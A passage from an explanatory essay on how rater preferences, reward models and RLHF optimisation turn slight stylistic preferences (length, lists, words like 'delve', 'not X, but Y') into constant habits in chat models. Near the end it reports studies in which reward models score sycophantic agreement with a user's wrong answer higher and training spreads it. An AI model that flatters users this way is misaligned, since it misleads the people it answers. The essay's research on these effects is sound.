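Sentences can also repeat a pattern without sharing many words. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, call such a sequence a template if it recurs often enough in a body of text. They had the open model OLMo-7B summarise film reviews and listed the 100 most common six-word templates in the summaries. About 97% of the summaries contained at least one of these. Across several tasks, models used templates more than human writers did.

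### Testing the words on raters

Juzek and Ward suspected that raters' preferences had led models to use words like "delve", and in 2024 they tested for this preference in an experiment. They had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts in two versions, one with at least three of 21 such words and one with none. They then recruited 201 people in India (before exclusions) to choose between the versions. Participants slightly preferred the version without the words, but the difference could have been due to chance.

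The result depended on "delve". In half of the 30 pairs, the word appeared in the first sentence of one version, and raters favoured the other version by roughly 58 to 42. In the remaining pairs they leaned the other way, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Juzek and Ward think some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also blame their materials, since forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse. The experiment therefore found that raters disliked "delve" in the first sentence, but it did not settle whether they like the other words.

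A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), fixed the main problems. Juzek and Ward first looked for words that training might have promoted. They compared two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model: Base, which only continues text, and Instruct, a chat model whose training included preference data. They had both versions continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

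Each version wrote a little over two million words, so 0.6 per million means only one or two occurrences, and the reported increase of 8,342% is very imprecise. The general pattern is well supported, though. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the real authors did in the second halves of their abstracts.

The researchers then scored each word by dividing its percentage increase by 1,000, and added up the scores of the words in each text. One "nuanced" adds about 8.3 and one "underscore" about 2.8. To get texts that differed naturally, they had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, without asking for any particular vocabulary. They discarded versions that were the wrong length or contained "delve" or other notorious AI words. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring remaining versions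 of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, with almost the same length (105 and 104 words).

AI companies often recruit raters in poorer countries where many people speak English, so Juzek and Ward did the same. Of their 400 recruits, 90% were in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Of the 4,039 ratings the researchers kept, 52.4% favoured the word-heavy version and 47.6% favoured the other. If all these ratings were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in only about two of every thousand experiments.

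The judgments were not independent, because the same people judged the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and reported a highly significant result. But that test compares 52.4% with zero, when it should compare it with 50%. The model's figures imply a margin of error of about three points, so the true rate could be between 49% and 55%. A slight preference is therefore likely, but the experiment does not establish it.

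The preference also vanished where the scores predicted it would be strongest. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Perhaps "nuanced" had become as conspicuous as "delve". The researchers noticed the difference only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

### Exclusions and the two Llamas

Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 recruits, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 had failed attention checks in which a sentence in the middle of an abstract told them to click the left button. Another 18 had answered too fast to have read the texts, and 11 had completed too few pairs. Other online studies have had similar exclusion rates. None of the criteria depends on which abstract a person preferred, so the exclusions are unlikely to have created the preference.

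They do limit which raters the 52.4% describes. People who click at random would pull the figure towards 50%, while people who skim for impressive words would raise it. A company with many hurried raters could therefore find a weaker or stronger preference than Juzek and Ward did.

The comparison between the two Llamas has a different weakness. It can't isolate the effect of preference data, because in turning Base into Instruct, developers also trained it on example answers, tool use and safety. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to make a model overuse words, which leaves preference training as the most plausible cause. Later studies weakened that argument by finding that example answers change a model's wording considerably. The experiment is evidence that people may like these words a little, but it can't show that people's ratings made Llama overuse them.

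### Sentence patterns in preference data

The evidence on sentence patterns comes from choices already recorded in preference datasets. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public datasets, two with human raters and two with LLM judges, and adjusted for length. They report that raters favour answers containing "rather than" and that open reward models also score them higher. They also tested the reward models on sentences with the "rather than" clause, without it, and with a substitute clause of the same length that made no contrast.

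Peng and colleagues tested whether a preference for "not X, but Y" depends on the sentence needing the contrast. They took answers where the contrast was correct but unnecessary and reordered it as "Y, not X". Three of five reward models preferred the original order, in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that were not ties. A fourth preferred it weakly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Two LLM judges also favoured keeping a contrast that nothing in the context had suggested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly and GPT-6.1-sol only slightly. Neither favoured the pattern more strongly when the context called for it. These judges seem to reward how the sentence sounds, but the study did not test human raters.

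### Is familiar text more popular?

A broader theory covers whole answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), typicality bias means a tendency of raters to favour familiar, predictable text over equally good text that is less so. The researchers measure typicality by the probability that a base model such as Llama Base gives to an answer. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

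Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is how well the answer does its job, π_ref is the base model's probability for the answer, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival, a fairly ordinary gap, would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

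This effect is larger than the one for single words, but two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The regression had no term for length, clarity or coherence, and a muddled answer is both unhelpful and hard to predict. In a later experiment, reported in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality, but several came out incoherent. In one, a river had not existed for centuries and had also just been erased from a map. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Some of the effect Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured may likewise be a sound preference for text that makes sense.

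They also checked four more datasets, without matching the answers for correctness. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. Human choices between summaries of Reddit posts gave some of the lowest figures, from 52% to 56%. GPT-4 supplied the labels for another of the four datasets, so that result does not measure human preferences.

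Typicality bias may explain some kinds of formulaic wording better than others. It could help explain why a chat model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee keeps returning to the pun about getting mugged, or why its stories about a bear keep opening with an old bear walking through the morning mist. Many jokes and openings are about equally good, so a slight preference for the familiar could determine the choice. Typicality bias is a poor explanation for "nuanced", which Llama's base model hardly ever used, because a preference for what a base model finds probable should, if anything, discourage that word.

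### Training changes the writing more than the judging

Language models now do much of the judging, so if training made them favour predictable text, that preference could reinforce itself. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. They had the model from each training stage write very short stories, then used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising each word was. OLMo-2's trained versions wrote stories that were 7% to 9% less surprising than its base version's, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. Almost all of the drop came when the models learned from example answers, and the preference training that followed did not add to it.

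In each model family, stories from the preference-trained version were more predictable to the family's fully trained model than stories from the version before it, but they were no more predictable to an outside model. Preference training apparently moved the writing further towards the family's own style.

The same versions then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. With length held fixed, the best estimate for every trained version was that its preference for the more predictable story had grown by less than one percentage point. The data can't rule out growth of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most. The pairs also mixed stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictability is hard to separate from a preference for trained models' stories.

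Nik Khah and Bahreini tested small models, so their result doesn't contradict a typicality bias in people. Their result also concerns change during training, so it doesn't rule out that a judge could favour predictable text from the start. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that LLM judges favour answers that are easier for them to predict. This tendency statistically accounted for 61% of their preference for answers from related models.

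### Other sources of formulaic wording

Models pick up many sentence templates very early in training. Shaib and colleagues found that 76% of the templates in model-written text were common patterns in the pre-training data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. OLMo had learned these templates by its first saved checkpoint, long before raters were involved, and later training did not remove them. By contrast, the 21 favourite words of ChatGPT that Juzek and Ward studied were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, and the researchers found no variety of English in which they were especially common.

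Example answers are another likely source of formulaic wording. Peng and colleagues found that "not X, but Y" became more frequent after training on example answers in all five open model families they examined. It rose again after preference training in the two families where they could check, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In both families' preference data, the preferred answers contained the pattern more often than the rejected ones. However, Zamaraeva and colleagues found no increase in Tülu 3's use of "rather than" in English after preference training. The counts are small in both studies, and neither study retrained a model with the pattern removed from its data.

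Many example answers now come from other models, which can pass on their habits. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* suggests this as a reason why three different models all wrote "hung in the air". Preference data can also pass on habits without reflecting anyone's taste. Olmo 3's developers, for example, counted a large model's answers as chosen without judging them. The instructions given to the models that write the data can also affect wording. In the dataset UltraFeedback, models were given a randomly chosen principle for each answer, and Zamaraeva and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest increased the use of "rather than".

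Nobody has measured what share of formulaic wording comes from ratings. Ratings probably contribute, since training can amplify slight preferences, but preference training alone doesn't produce the habits people now complain about. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, used "rather than" no more often than people writing papers in 2019 did. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used it at well over ten times that rate when writing papers from the same titles and abstracts. The newer models' training must differ in some way, but OpenAI has not published the data that would show how.

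## Why do raters lean on style, and is it a mistake?

People who rate chatbots' answers say they care most about helpfulness and accuracy. PRISM, a dataset that includes many conversations on controversial subjects, can be used to compare what people say with how they rate. Before chatting, participants marked how important seven qualities were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. Being helpful and relevant averaged 90, and being factual and informative averaged 89. Participants then wrote their own prompts and scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt.

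In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one. Of the 12 text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the score, although the survey had never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. An answer one standard deviation more similar to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, scored 3.7 points higher, and one with the same increase in lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher.

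The researchers then checked whether people who valued a quality more also rewarded the text feature meant to capture it. On average they did not. But some of the features were crude (the one for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words), so this is only weak evidence that people don't know what they want. When the researchers used other participants' opinions of each model instead, they found that people who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others considered strong in it.

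People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when rating answers in later ones. So people's stated preferences predict their ratings to some extent, especially preferences about something as concrete as length.

### Length is easier to see than accuracy

A reader can see at once that an answer is long, but has to know or look up the facts to tell whether it is accurate. Raters may therefore treat length as a sign of substance. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. When participants rated the answers they had chosen, they scored longer ones as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference.

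The link was weak, and nobody checked whether the longer answers were more accurate. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, so a longer one may often have told the reader more. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and his co-authors missed errors in assertive text, which is stronger evidence that raters can rely on style instead of checking what an answer says.

Another way to test the explanation is to make length harder to see. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, used 100 PRISM prompts with two answers each. One group read the answers, and another heard a synthetic voice speak them and could not skip ahead. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers.

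That difference only just reached statistical significance, and listening differs from reading in other ways. For instance, long speech takes more time, which may have made listeners less fond of it. If the result holds, some of the preference for length comes from seeing a large block of text at a glance, but most of the preference remained when people could only listen.

### Answering someone else's question

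Raters may fall back on which answer looks better when they have little idea what would be useful to the person asking. For example, a contractor judging answers about boiling eggs may not know whether the person is cooking or writing a cookbook.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested this by telling raters more about the person asking. For example, a good answer to their prompt "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. Language models invented plausible details of this kind, and people judged pairs of answers with or without them. When raters had the details, the share of their written reasons that cited surface features such as style, tone or length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. They also agreed with each other somewhat more, though most of the increases were too small to rule out chance.

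Raters who saw the details also had to check both answers against each one before choosing, so this checking, rather than the details themselves, may have drawn their attention to content. The reasons people write down may also differ from what swayed them.

PRISM's participants and Arena's voters write their own prompts, and they still prefer longer answers. Broukhim and colleagues compared the original PRISM scores with scores from outsiders who read the same answers, and the averages differed by only 0.4 points out of 100. The outsiders were about as generous, but they could still have liked different answers. Many of PRISM's participants may not have needed an answer either, since they were taking part in a study.

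Raters may also differ from users in background. In MultiPref, experts relied less on length than ordinary crowdworkers did, which suggests that knowing the subject reduces this reliance. Other differences between people seem to matter less. When Chen and colleagues added demographics and chatbot experience to a model that predicted which answers PRISM participants would prefer, its predictions became slightly worse. Hiring raters with the same mix of ages and nationalities as a chatbot's users might therefore change the ratings very little.

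### Two answers on one screen

A rater usually sees two answers together, while a user usually sees one. Psychologists call these situations joint and separate evaluation and have found that people can value the same thing differently in each.

In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them. Four other groups each considered a single figure. The table gives average happiness on a scale from 1 to 9.

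| Copies sold | Students who compared all four figures | Students who saw only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

For students who compared the figures, selling 240 copies instead of 80 added 5.2 points of happiness. Between groups that were each shown only one figure, the difference was 0.7 points and could have been due to chance. Hsee and Zhang call this exaggeration "distinction bias". By analogy, a rater who sees a 300-word answer next to a 200-word one may care about a difference that a user with only one answer would never notice.

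The bias depends on the kind of difference. Even students who saw only one sales figure felt far worse if it was zero than if it was 80, because having no buyers is plainly bad. The bias also disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grades, since students already know what a B is worth. Similarly, a rater with a clear idea of how long an answer should be might be less affected by seeing two answers together.

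In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments and reproduced the poem-book result. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists their combined outcome as mixed.

Side-by-side viewing can also draw attention away from appearance. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Those who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the smaller, neater one.

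Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 dictionary entries is a lot until they see 20,000, but anyone can judge a torn cover. Facts in a chatbot's answer may also be hard to judge without a comparison. A reader who sees only an answer that gives five minutes for a hard yolk may judge it by its neat layout. A reader who also sees an answer that says eleven minutes can tell that at least one of them is wrong. Joint evaluation could therefore exaggerate a difference in length between two answers and also expose a mistake.

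Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) came close to testing this on model answers in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. The two methods agreed on only about 40% of 500 pairs. Most of the disagreements involved a tie under one method, but in 14% of pairs the methods favoured opposite answers. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since one person's choice matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time.

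People showed no preference for longer answers when they compared answers side by side. However, every answer came from the same small model and was limited to 128 tokens, so the answers couldn't differ much in length or layout. A better test would take a plain answer and a heavily formatted one with the same content, show them together to some people and separately to others, and compare the gap in ratings between the two groups.

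Comparing two answers can also help people recognise quality. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model carried out 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Practising lawyers favoured the answer intended to be better about 67% of the time when they compared two answers, and 54% when they scored answers with a detailed checklist. Comparing also took less than half as long. But the lawyers scored single answers with a checklist rather than by overall impression, and the better answers may also have been better presented, so the study can't show how much of the advantage came from seeing two answers together.

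### Preferences formed on the spot

All these explanations assume that a rater already has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form preferences when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind, so a different wording or setting can change their answers.

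The researchers looked for such instability in PRISM by finding pairs of nearly identical prompts and answers that the same person had scored. In 136 of the 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then examined 44 of these pairs in which the text was identical. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 points, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

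Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 57% of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, like the greeting, and 32% reflected a preference constructed on the spot, like the answer about Kanye West. These percentages don't describe ratings in general, because the researchers chose the cases for being inconsistent. In about four-fifths of the near-identical pairs, the scores were less than 15 points apart. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

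Raters' preferences are less stable when the answers are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same answer again in 74% of their "much better" choices but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. In *Compare without Despair* (2024), raters saw five different pairs of summaries of each news article, all written by the same two models. They picked the same model only 46% of the time.

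Ghafouri and colleagues' argument suggests why style might matter, though they did not study it. A person with no settled view still has to choose, and may go by headings and bold text because they are easy to see.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare a formatted answer with an equally good plain one. If 200 always choose the formatted answer and the other 800 choose at random, the formatted answer will get about 600 votes. Movva and colleagues' estimate for Arena implies a similar share. The total would be the same if all 1,000 people mildly preferred formatting, so a developer who sees only the votes can't tell whether most people like formatting or are indifferent to it.

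### Are readers entitled to their taste?

Raters are not necessarily wrong to reward style. A clear layout saves the reader time, and a kind sentence may be what a worried person needs. Researchers also decide what counts as style and what counts as content, and in a condolence letter the two are hard to separate. For such writing, the only measure of quality is what readers think of it. A researcher who calls warmth a bias and subtracts its effect from the ratings has not found the answer's true quality, and may only have replaced the readers' taste with a preference for brisk prose.

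Some evidence supports the view that length is a matter of taste. In PRISM, people who asked for short answers rewarded length less. Chen and colleagues estimated that people differ consistently in how much they reward length, although six conversations per person were too few to measure any one person's taste well. Judging by appearance can also be sensible. If writers who take care over layout usually take care over facts, a reader with no time to check the facts will do better by choosing the tidier answer.

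The argument works well for the bulleted cooking times, which are easy to follow at the stove. Some readers would prefer paragraphs, but researchers have no special authority to settle a disagreement between readers.

Choosing an answer for its style is a mistake when the rater wanted a correct answer and the chosen one is wrong. Suppose a rater picks an answer for its tidy layout, and it gives five minutes for a hard yolk. Told that a hard yolk takes eleven minutes, the rater would presumably choose the other answer. The choice is therefore a mistake by the rater's own standard, whatever the researcher's taste. PRISM's participants put factual answers near the top of their list.

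It is harder to judge whether favoring "Great question!" is a mistake, because no missing fact would change the rater's mind. A rater who enjoys the phrase can still enjoy it after learning that it swayed their choice. But a contractor's taste, even if legitimate, doesn't show what the cook would like to read. This is less of a problem on Arena, where voters judge replies to their own prompts.

People can also sincerely choose something and then enjoy it less than they would have enjoyed the alternative. Hsee and Zhang offered students a choice between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were assigned one option without knowing about the other. Those who recalled a success and ate the smaller chocolate were much happier, averaging 2.4 on a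 scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.7 for those who recalled a failure and ate the larger one. Seeing both chocolates apparently made students overestimate how much size would matter.

A rater comparing two answers could overestimate the value of a little extra cheerfulness in the same way. The analogy is loose, since distinction bias concerns differences of degree and a greeting is either present or absent. People may also enjoy a cheerful opening less when every answer starts with the same phrase, which a single comparison can't reveal. To find out whether "Great question!" improves an answer, a developer would have to ask people who receive it while they are trying to get something done.

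## How does training turn a slight preference into a constant habit?

Most of the human preferences described so far are modest. Arena's voters choose a formatted answer over an equally long plain one about 60% of the time, and Juzek and Ward's raters chose the abstract with more of the words that a chat model overuses 52.4% of the time. A model that matched these preferences would use lists and those words a little more often than before. Yet some chat models put lists, bold text or a particular phrase in nearly every answer.

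Training can exaggerate a preference at two stages. First, the reward model may give a feature more weight than human raters do. The language model then learns to write whatever scores highest, which can change its behaviour greatly even if the bonus for a feature is small and matches the raters' preference.

### How reward models depart from people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims and few specific ones). They used GPT-4o and the double-rewrite method to make counterfactual pairs. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

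For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Most judges were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those questions required knowledge of their field. Four reward models then scored the same pairs.

The researchers report two measures, skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature is preferred. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model scores one version higher and most people prefer the other. Suppose a reward model scores the longer answer higher in 50 of 100 pairs, and most people prefer the longer answer only in the other 50. Both then have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

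People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models favoured it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also favoured vague answers far more often than people did. But the reward models favoured more structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. This human preference is much stronger than the 57% in Soumik's small test, perhaps because rewriting an answer to be "more structured" can also improve the order of its points.

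Miscalibration averaged 39.4%. It was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Given the skews measured for jargon, reward models and people would disagree on about 49% of pairs if their choices were unrelated, so the models' choices on jargon were not useful for predicting people's.

Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The reward model had learned to favor features that people slightly disliked on the whole, so it had not just amplified their preferences.

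The reward model's training data suggests how this happens. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with expertise, so a reward model can predict choices fairly well by rewarding it. The model still gives jargon a higher score in a counterfactual pair, where only the jargon differs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human, but Wang and colleagues note that language models labelled some of the datasets in this collection, so these preferences may partly have come from language models.

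Skew can make a reward model look more extreme than it is. Suppose 55 in 100 raters prefer bullets, and a reward model learns this exactly by adding 0.2 to the score of any bulleted answer. It will score the bulleted version higher in every matched pair, for a skew of 100%, even though it correctly predicts a 55% chance that a rater will prefer that version. But this can't explain the results for length and jargon. A reward model that had accurately learned these people's dislike of jargon would have given answers with jargon lower scores, and its skew would have been close to zero.

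Reward models can also score a long incorrect answer above a concise correct one. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of HelpSteer3 and another on the multilingual part, then tested both on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. When both answers were concise, the English reward model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect answer was long and the correct one concise, this rate fell to 59.8%. The multilingual reward model's rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

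Training may turn a slight preference for longer answers into a habit partly because length is easy to learn. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked reward models' confidence about each pair of answers during training. Confidence stayed low for most pairs. Where it was high, the models usually favoured the longer answer, including in the pairs they got wrong. For one dataset, the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the preferred answer. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs was right only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing. It had fewer pairs to learn from, but the drop suggests that the original model had learned little besides length.

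Style probably matters most when two answers are otherwise similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people considered similar in quality.

Reward models also differ in the styles they prefer. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two reward models and four LLM judges choose between answers that took the same position in different styles. When given no information about the user, five of the six leaned towards longer and more confident answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise ones. Several favoured a cold tone over a warm one, the opposite of what Arena's voters seem to like. Ghate and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the same answers, so this contrast with human voters is only suggestive.

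They also gave the models a description of a user and two answers, one that fitted the user's values and one that fitted the user's preferred style. All six models chose the stylistic match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. The models had no instruction about whether to put values or style first, and a user might well have put values first.

### From a small bonus to a large change

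Even a reward model that measured raters' tastes perfectly could produce a habit, because of what the policy's training aims for. As in InstructGPT, the usual goal is a high score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy gives it. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

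Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the policy's average score. The second measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and is zero if the policy has not changed. β sets how heavily drift is penalized, so a small β lets the policy change a lot if that raises its score.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, a tiny shift of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. Differentiating with respect to π(y), with a constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

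r(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The best policy keeps the starting model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

In the egg example, the plain answer scored 1.0 and the bulleted one 1.5. Suppose these are the only two answers and the starting model gives each half the time. If β is 1, the odds of the bulleted answer become exp(0.5), or 1.65 to 1, and the trained model gives it 62% of the time, exactly the share of raters who would pick it. If β is 0.05, the odds become exp(0.5 / 0.05), or about 22,000 to 1, and users almost never see the plain answer, even though 38% of raters would prefer it. Small values of β are realistic, since Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04.

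The same calculation applies to a feature that many different answers share. Suppose that the feature adds b to the score whatever else the answer contains, and that answers with and without it otherwise score alike. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the feature appearing by exp(b / β).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 52.4% preference from the word experiment corresponds to a bonus of b = log(0.524 / 0.476), or 0.096. With the penalty β set to 0.05, training multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by exp(0.096 / 0.05), about 6.8. If 10% of the starting model's answers have the feature, the odds start at 1 to 9, and training raises the share to about 43%. The table gives the results for other preferences and penalties, always starting from 10%.

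| Raters choosing the answer with the feature | β = 0.5 | β = 0.12 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 12% | 20% | 43% |
| 55% | 14% | 37% | 86% |
| 60% | 20% | 77% | 99.7% |

This is an idealised illustration, not a forecast for any real model. Developers often rescale scores, which changes what a given β means. Training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, and features seldom act independently. For instance, a list may raise a recipe's score but lower a poem's. The table's figures also hold only if the reward model has learned the preference exactly, and it may have learned a larger one or none at all.

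The effect of training also depends on how common a feature is at the start. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for features that an answer either has or lacks. Other things being equal, the change is largest when the starting model is divided between the two kinds of answer. A feature in one answer in 1,000 would reach only about 0.7% with the 6.8-fold increase above. They also show that when the penalty is weak, training can spread a feature even though answers with it score lower on average, if a few of those answers score exceptionally well.

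Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model but starts from the same goal and has the same ideal solution, so the arithmetic applies there too, with the same reservations.

### What happened in real training

Much of the early evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, who trained small Llama models on three preference datasets. In human choices between answers to general questions, the chosen answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs, and the correlation between length and the reward model's score among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. The corresponding figures were 59.6% and 0.55 for votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% and 0.67 for synthetic preferences about conversations.

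On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 during reinforcement learning, and scores rose. To see how much of the gain came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on the general questions, compared with 27% on the synthetic conversations and 53% on the technical questions, though the technical answers had started close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

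They then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On the general questions, a panel of language models simulating human raters preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, against 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. The panel may favour long answers. But when the longest of eight answers from the starting model was used instead, the panel preferred it only 48% of the time, although these answers were even longer, so the panel was not judging on length alone.

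Under the formula, a stronger penalty should restrain the growth. Tripling the penalty to 0.12 cut the average answer on the general questions from 230 tokens to 120, but it made almost no difference to length on the other two datasets. The formula is therefore an unreliable guide to what a particular training run will do.

HelpSteer3 is a more recent example with a much larger model. In its three English subsets, preferred answers were 8.7% to 19.4% longer than rejected ones. Wang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 against each of their two reward models and measured its answers on three sets of test prompts. The table gives the results for one set, Arena Hard.

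| Average per answer | Before training | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Bold phrases | 5.5 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| List items | 10.2 | 23.7 | 8.4 |

With the English reward model, answers became 3.4 to 3.8 times as long on all three sets. The preferred English answers in the training data had averaged only about 1,800 to 2,300 characters, so the policy was writing answers of a length that rarely if ever appeared in that data. The reward model had learned from the raters' choices that somewhat longer answers were somewhat better, and the policy kept lengthening its answers even though the raters had never judged whether 10,000 characters was too much.

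One prompt was a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The original model gave a tune and a short explanation. After training with the English reward model, it added a guide to the notation, a commentary on its own tune, a list of software and tips for composing more tunes. Wang and colleagues defend such answers as useful to beginners, since a reader can skip the extra sections. The trained model also scored much higher on all three benchmarks, but language models judge those benchmarks, and the longer answers may have raised the scores.

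By contrast, preferred answers in the multilingual reward model's data were only 3.6% longer than rejected ones, and the policy trained with that model kept its answers about the same length. Headings were more than three times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, and the policy doubled its use of headings. Preferred answers also had 76.5% more bold phrases, but the policy used slightly fewer of them than before, so an imbalance in the data evidently doesn't always become a habit. The two reward models also learned from different raters and languages, so the smaller length gap may not be the only reason their effects differed.

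Optimisation can also make honest replies more common when the reward model favours them. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had reward models score replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, which imitates the effect of training without changing the model. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the prompts where it had the higher average score, and made corrections more common on the others.

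### Why more comparisons may not remove the habit

If users come to dislike a habit, training again on new comparisons can correct it only if some of them are mixed pairs, where one answer has the habit and the other doesn't. Shapira and colleagues point out that only such pairs can change how a reward model scores a feature.

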